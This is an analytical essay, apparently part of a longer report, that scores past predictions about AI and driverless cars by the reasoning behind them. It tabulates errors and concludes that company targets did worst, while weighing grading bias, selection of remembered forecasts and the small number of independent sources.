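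Neural networks also remain hard to understand from the inside, as Marcus complained, and household robots still do little more than clean floors.

Marcus still makes predictions, and now puts dates on them. Looking back on 2025, he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for that year as correct, and he predicted that human-level AI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was grading himself, but he was right that it didn't arrive in 2025, when Musk had expected it. He was less convincing when he wrote that many people would agree AI had reached diminishing returns from scaling, since less than a year later AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

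### How to judge a date that is still ahead

A forecast of human-level AI by 2099 can't be proven wrong yet, but we can check whether the world of 2026 is what we would expect if the forecast were right. Suppose that in 2018 you gave a 50% chance to human-level AI arriving around 2035 and a 50% chance to it arriving around 2100. You then learn that the AI of 2026 can often complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. If you think this was 60% likely given the 2035 date and 10% likely given the 2100 date, the odds become six to one in favour of 2035, a probability of about 86%.

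Those percentages are made up, and people can reasonably choose others. Someone who thinks writing software has little to do with general intelligence might choose 60% and 40%, which would raise the chance of the earlier date only from 50% to 60%. But few, if any, views would treat such progress as evidence that human-level AI is further away.

The software figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calculates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

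A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long, which is a little over six doublings away. At METR's rate, models would reach it in the autumn of 2028. If each doubling took twice as long, they would reach it in the summer of 2030.

This extrapolation could easily fail, as the one for Go did. Most of METR's tasks are software tasks with checkable answers, and succeeding half the time is not good enough for most jobs. A model with a time horizon of a year might still be unable to change a nappy or interpret a picture reliably. So the figures don't show that human-level AI will arrive by 2030.

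They are much harder to reconcile with the latest dates. Seven of the 18 people in Ford's book said 2118 or later. For them to be right, progress would have to stop for a very long time, or the remaining problems, such as vision, reliability and robot hands, would have to take almost another century. Neither is impossible, but these seven dates look too late, and the 20 votes for "never" in Etzioni's poll look wrong. The dates from 2068 to 2098 are probably too late as well, though this is less certain. Marcus's 2050 and the 2016 survey's 2061 are still quite possible if the physical parts of human work turn out to be as hard as Brooks thinks.

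Experts have also moved their forecasts earlier. In the survey that Grace began in 2016, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round, according to AI Impacts. They evidently now think that 2060 was too late, although 2047 may be no more accurate.

Who was right may still depend on how human-level AI is defined. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person, the 2016 survey used a much stricter definition, and Ford let his interviewees define the term. AI could meet the first definition decades before it meets the second. Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 might therefore be right on an easy definition and far too early on a strict one, and both he and Brooks could claim to be right.

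## Which kinds of reasoning did best

Company targets did worst under almost any way of counting. The other kinds of reasoning are much harder to rank. Predictions based on precedent had the highest share correct, but all of those in the table below come from Rodney Brooks, and in several he predicted only that something wouldn't happen before a certain year.

The table covers 32 predictions from the cases. The researchers' predicted dates for the six survey tasks range from one of the earliest they gave to the latest. The signed error for a "not before" date is measured from that year, as if it were the forecaster's best guess. If an event fell inside a stated window, the signed error is zero.

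| Who and what | Made | Deadline | Claim | Task | Reasoning | Verdict | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, Google: his son needs no driving test | 2015 | 2019 | Deployment | Physical | Company target | Too early | At least +7 |
| Google: self-driving technology on the market | 2015 | 2020 | Deployment | Physical | Company target | Right, if a small taxi service counts | 0 |
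| Wang, Baidu: driverless cars on sale | 2015 | 2020 | Deployment | Physical | Company target | Too early | At least +6 |
| Fields, Ford: high-volume driverless car | 2016 | 2021 | Deployment | Physical | Company target | Too early | At least +5 |
| Zimmer, Lyft: most rides driverless | 2016 | 2021 | Deployment | Physical | Company target | Too early | At least +5 |
| General Motors: launch at scale | 2017 | 2019 | Deployment | Physical | Company target | Too early | At least +7 |
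| Honda: Level 3 car | 2017 | 2020 | Deployment | Physical | Company target | Too early | +1 |
| Musk: a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Deployment | Physical | Company target | Too early | At least +6 |
| Brooks: driverless taxis in ten cities | 2018 | Not before 2025 | Deployment | Physical | Precedent | Right | +1 |
| Brooks: taxis with free choice of stops | 2018 | Not before 2032 | Deployment | Physical | Precedent | Too late | −8 |
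| Brooks: lab robot gets around a home | 2018 | Not before 2026 | Capability | Physical | Precedent | Right, unless four-legged robots count | At least 0 |
| Brooks: lab robot carries packages indoors | 2018 | Not before 2025 | Capability | Physical | Precedent | Right | At least +1 |
| Brooks: "next big thing" after deep learning | 2018 | 2023 to 2027 | Capability | Digital | Precedent | Right, if language models count | 0 |
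| Brooks: good conversational agent in use | 2018 | 2025 | Deployment | Digital | Precedent | Probably right | 0 |
| Brooks: press says deep learning is over | 2018 | 2020 | Neither | Neither | Precedent | Too early | Unknown |
| Bostrom: program beats the best at Go | 2014 | 2024 | Capability | Digital | Trend | Too late | −8 |
| Brundage: Atari median of 190–250% | 2016 | 2016 | Capability | Digital | Trend | Too early, unless tuning is allowed | +1 |
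| Brundage: Atari median of 300–500% | 2017 | 2017 | Capability | Digital | Trend | Right | 0 |
| Brundage: Atari mean of 1,500–4,000% | 2017 | 2017 | Capability | Digital | Trend | Right | 0 |
| Kurzweil: valid Turing test | 2017 | 2029 | Capability | Digital | Hardware | Pending | – |
| Cotra: transformative AI affordable | 2020 | 2050 | Capability | Digital | Hardware | Pending | – |
| Coulom: program beats the best at Go | 2014 | 2024 | Capability | Digital | Intuition | Too late | −8 |
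| Hinton: AI reads scans better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021 | Capability | Digital | Intuition | Too early | At least +5 |
| Survey: theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | 2066 | Capability | Digital | Intuition | Too late | −40 |
| Survey: best Putnam entrants | 2016 | 2051 | Capability | Digital | Intuition | Too late | −26 |
| Survey: quicksort code | 2016 | 2026 | Capability | Digital | Intuition | Too late | −5 |
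| Survey: history essay | 2016 | 2023 | Capability | Digital | Intuition | Right | 0 |
| Survey: Angry Birds | 2016 | 2020 | Capability | Digital | Intuition | Too early | At least +3 |
| Survey: folding laundry | 2016 | 2021 | Capability | Physical | Intuition | Too early | At least +2 |
| McKinsey: Level 4 cars in limited areas | 2017 | 2022 | Deployment | Physical | Intuition | Right | 0 |
| Marcus: a car that takes you anywhere | 2018 | Not before 2028 | Capability | Physical | Intuition | Too late | −4 |
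| Musk: AI "vastly smarter than humans" | 2020 | 2025 | Capability | Digital | Intuition | Too early | At least +1 |

Musk's 2020 forecast counts as expert intuition because he gave no model, although he isn't a specialist in AI.

### How each kind of reasoning scored

Thirty of the predictions are settled, and ten of those were right:

| Reasoning | Settled | Right | Too early | Too late | Median signed error | Median error, ignoring direction |
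|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | About 0 | At least 0.5 years |
| Trend extrapolation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 years |
| Expert intuition | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | At least 4 years |
| Company target | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 | At least +5.5 | At least 5.5 years |
| Hardware extrapolation | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |

Forecasts based on expert intuition had a median signed error of zero only because their errors cancelled out. Six of the eleven missed by four years or more, some too early and others too late. The company targets that missed all did so in the same direction.

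Part of the gap between precedent and intuition comes from how the forecasts were worded. Four of Brooks's seven predictions are "not before" dates, which are easy to get right. The survey's dates are much harder to get right because they count only if the event came in that exact year. Reading them as deadlines ("by 2066") would raise expert intuition's score from two out of eleven to five.

The wording of predictions can greatly affect a forecaster's record. In an extreme case, the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. Luu, a programmer who has graded many forecasters, explains that Caplan mostly takes the safe side against people with unrealistic opinions. This is useful, but someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

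### Different methods, different subjects

All eight company targets are about cars, and both hardware extrapolations, Kurzweil's and Cotra's, are about machines that think. Even if the dates in those extrapolations had already passed, comparing the two methods would largely mean comparing predictions about cars with predictions about thinking machines. Comparing capability claims with deployment claims has nearly the same problem, since eleven of the twelve settled deployment claims are about physical tasks.

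The subject of a prediction seems to matter. Eight of the ten misses on physical tasks were too early, while five of the nine on digital tasks were too late. But companies made seven of the eight physical predictions that were too early, so we can't tell from the table whether the errors arose because cars are hard to forecast or because companies forecast poorly.

A 2022 tournament helps because the same people forecast both kinds of subject. The organisers recruited 80 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts. Both groups worked in teams for four months on questions about threats to humanity, and the organisers gave prizes for good written reasons, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting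 tournament?* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that have been settled.

The superforecasters were too pessimistic about software and too optimistic about industrial plants:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% likely | 8.6% likely | It did |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |
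| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |

The superforecasters weren't selling capture plants, but they still overestimated how much the plants would capture by a factor of about 32. People who weren't selling cars would therefore probably also have predicted self-driving cars too early, though perhaps by less.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts about AI from the previous 18 months and found that the heads of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. Someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. These leaders had at least as much to gain from exciting forecasts as Ford or General Motors did, but their errors were far smaller.

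This doesn't excuse the car executives, because the AI leaders were mostly forecasting the next step of something that already worked, a few months ahead, whereas Ford was forecasting a car that nobody had built, five years ahead. Waymo has also hit its recent targets for opening in new cities. Company targets seem to be useful mainly when the product already works. The cases contain only one comparable statement about software from 2014 to 2020, Mark Zuckerberg's on seeing, hearing and language. It isn't in the table because its three parts got different verdicts.

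### When people answered nearly the same question

The fairest way to compare kinds of reasoning is to look at people who used different ones to predict the same event, and the closest match is on Go. In 2014, Bostrom extended a trend and Coulom used his judgement, and both predicted that a program would beat the best human players in about 2024. Both were wrong by about eight years, so the method made no difference to accuracy in this case.

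Musk was closer than Brooks on when driverless taxis would first work, but Brooks was much closer on how fast they would spread. Musk expected his service in 2020, while Brooks said that a service that picks people up and drops them off more or less where they like would not exist before 2032. One existed in San Francisco by the end of 2024, so if any company's service counts, Musk was four years too early and Brooks eight years too late. Musk also promised a million cars, which would presumably have served at least ten cities. Driverless taxis reached ten cities in 2026, six years after Musk's date and one year after Brooks's date for ten cities.

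Musk's advantage on the first question mostly disappears if we hold him to his prediction that Tesla would do it, since Tesla didn't carry passengers without an employee in the car until 2026. Brooks is not always right about how fast things spread, because precedent is a good guide to typical technologies but gives little warning of unusual ones. In his 2026 scorecard, he admits that he didn't foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times when he made his list and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate of 38% a year.

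The predictions by Hinton and Langlotz are more useful for judging which specialist to ask than which method to use, because both relied on a specialist's judgement and Langlotz gave no date. Hinton knew neural networks and was roughly right, on a ten-year timescale, about how well they would read some scans. Langlotz, who knew what radiologists do all day, was right that they would keep their jobs. A hospital deciding in 2016 how many radiologists to train needed knowledge of the job more than knowledge of neural networks.

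Kurzweil and the 2016 survey can be compared only loosely on mathematics. Kurzweil expected machines to reach human level by 2029. If that includes matching the best Putnam entrants and proving publishable theorems, his date was four years too late for the Putnam and three years too late for the theorems. The survey respondents' dates were 26 and 40 years too late. This reading favors Kurzweil's prediction, since most humans can do neither task. The survey did better on the first few years after it was taken, when about as many tasks were finished as respondents expected. Only about a quarter of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 came true.

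Two people who use the same method, extrapolating from hardware, can still reach dates 30 years apart. In Hadshar's account, replacing some of the inputs to Cotra's model with the superforecasters' own estimates lowers the chance that the computing power for transformative AI is affordable by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%, and moves the median date to around 2080. Sarma and colleagues observe that, across the field, people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

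### Expertise, feedback and simple trend lines

A well-known comparison of experts' and non-experts' predictions of human-level AI is best ignored, because AI Impacts traced it to a spreadsheet error. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had reported that experts did no better than anyone else at dating human-level AI. It used a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date. Leaving out dates after 2100, the experts' dates had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27.

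They also found that over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and that predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as the rest. This finding doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. Similarly, nearly half the median dates in the 2016 survey were exactly ten years away.

Armstrong and colleagues also explain that expert judgement tends to be better when the task repeats, when the expert can break it into parts, and above all when feedback comes quickly. Brundage's Atari forecasts met all three conditions. He could see within a year whether he was right, while someone who predicts a date of 2066 has to wait until then. The paper also distinguishes progress that needs only hard work from progress that needs a new idea, whose timing is far harder to predict. Its example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, which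 was unsolved at the time.

Luu asked what accurate forecasters have in common. He took a Wikipedia list of futurists and graded those whose predictions were old and clear enough, and none was right more than 10% of the time. He compared them with people he remembered as accurate, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. He also included Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, whose memos he found uncannily good about the internet but too vague to score. The poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to every subject and rarely studied their mistakes. The good ones knew their subject in depth and were hard on themselves.

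Luu admits that choosing the good forecasters from memory could bias the result. The cases here also only partly fit his conclusion. Coulom knew computer Go as well as almost anyone, but his prediction was off by eight years. The method he knew was about to be replaced by another. Hinton knew deep learning in depth but not radiology. So deep knowledge has to cover whatever will decide the outcome, which is often obvious only afterwards.

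The idea that good forecasters learn from their errors fits these cases better. Brundage and Brooks both reviewed their forecasts in public every year, and Brundage noticed which of his methods had worked. At the end of 2017, Brooks nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but he left the prediction out because he had no expertise in Bitcoin. Musk, by contrast, kept missing deadlines and setting new ones about as far ahead.

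In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. Members of the public did far worse. On AI progress, the experts clearly did better than the superforecasters, but both did poorly. Across four questions, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% has a score of 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

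Experts may have done better on AI because they understand their field better, but the climate questions suggest they may simply believe in their own field, which helps when the field is doing well. On climate, too, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and this made them less accurate. Todd found that AI experts did better than superforecasters, and that both expected too little progress. His scoring can't separate the two explanations either, because it covers a period in which almost any optimist about AI would have looked good.

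Experts did not foresee how soon AI would solve famous problems in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. He reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The error is about −28 years on a forecast less than two years old. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

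Individual forecasters in the tournament, including superforecasters, did not beat a rule that simply extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but that still didn't beat the trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, which suits such rules. The tournament is still the best evidence for trend extrapolation, and much stronger than Brundage's handful of Atari scores.

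A forecaster who extends a trend still has to decide what shape it has and whether a recent change in pace will last. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He thinks one of his mistakes was to assume that scores rise by equal steps. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points should expect the next gain to be bigger. Todd also had to guess whether a recent speed-up would last, and he chose a middle estimate.

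We can't tell from these results whom to believe about dates that are still far away. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100. The superforecasters' long-range answers were also inconsistent. According to Hadshar, in a survey after the tournament, their median chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. The chance by 2100 should be at least as high, because that period includes all the years up to 2070.

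### How much of the comparison survives

Anyone who grades predictions after the outcomes are known can bias the verdicts without noticing, and some of the verdicts in the table could reasonably go the other way. On a strict reading, Brooks's predictions about the conversational agent, the "next big thing" and the home robot no longer count as correct, which lowers the score for reasoning from precedent from five out of seven to two. Company targets drop from one out of eight to none. Trend extrapolation stays at two out of four and moves into first place. Which kind of reasoning ranks first therefore depends on how strictly the predictions are graded, but company targets rank last either way.

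The categories are more reliable, because the forecasters published their reasons before anyone knew the outcome. A few are still debatable. For example, General Motors cited its "current rate of change", which a reader could classify as trend extrapolation. Trend extrapolation would then have been right in two cases out of five.

Hindsight also makes good reasoning seem easier to identify than it was. Armstrong and colleagues compare the 1955 proposal for the conference that founded AI with a 1965 attack on the field by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Leading experts wrote the proposal. They had a careful plan and expected ten people to make significant progress in one summer. Dreyfus was an outsider with a combative style. A sensible reader at the time would have trusted the experts, but Dreyfus turned out to be far more accurate.

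The choice of predictions is a bigger problem, because the ones people remember are often ones that failed badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) deliberately logs the "loudest" predictions about AI, and only one of its five settled forecasts came true. Older collections are skewed differently. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of one set of AI forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

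This objection applies less to the result about companies than to the others. Driverless Future collected the industry's promises by March 2017, before most of their deadlines, so nobody picked them because they had failed. Of the eighteen promises on Brooks's slide whose deadlines have passed, at most three came true, and that many only if Waymo's service counts for everybody. There is no comparable list of many people's trend extrapolations or arguments from precedent.

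The most serious objection is that many of the predictions aren't independent. If each person, company or survey counts once, company targets have seven sources, expert intuition has six, trend extrapolation has two, and precedent has one. The seven companies were also watching one another and may have copied each other's optimism. Since Brooks is the only source for precedent, we can't tell whether arguing from precedent works or he is just good at forecasting. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few settled forecasts to measure anyone's calibration, and the 30 in the table are still too few.

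A forecast can be right for the wrong reason. Luu's best example is the futurist Patrick Dixon, who predicted in 1998 that software would always have bugs because programmers would forever be rewriting it for new chips. Software does still have bugs, but such rewriting causes hardly any of them. In a similar case from the table, Brooks's date for taxis in ten cities was right to within a year, but he expected a different kind of service.

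Few of the ten correct forecasts clearly got both the date and the reason right. McKinsey's is probably the best of them, because it predicted that the cars would be limited to certain areas and held back by uncommon situations.
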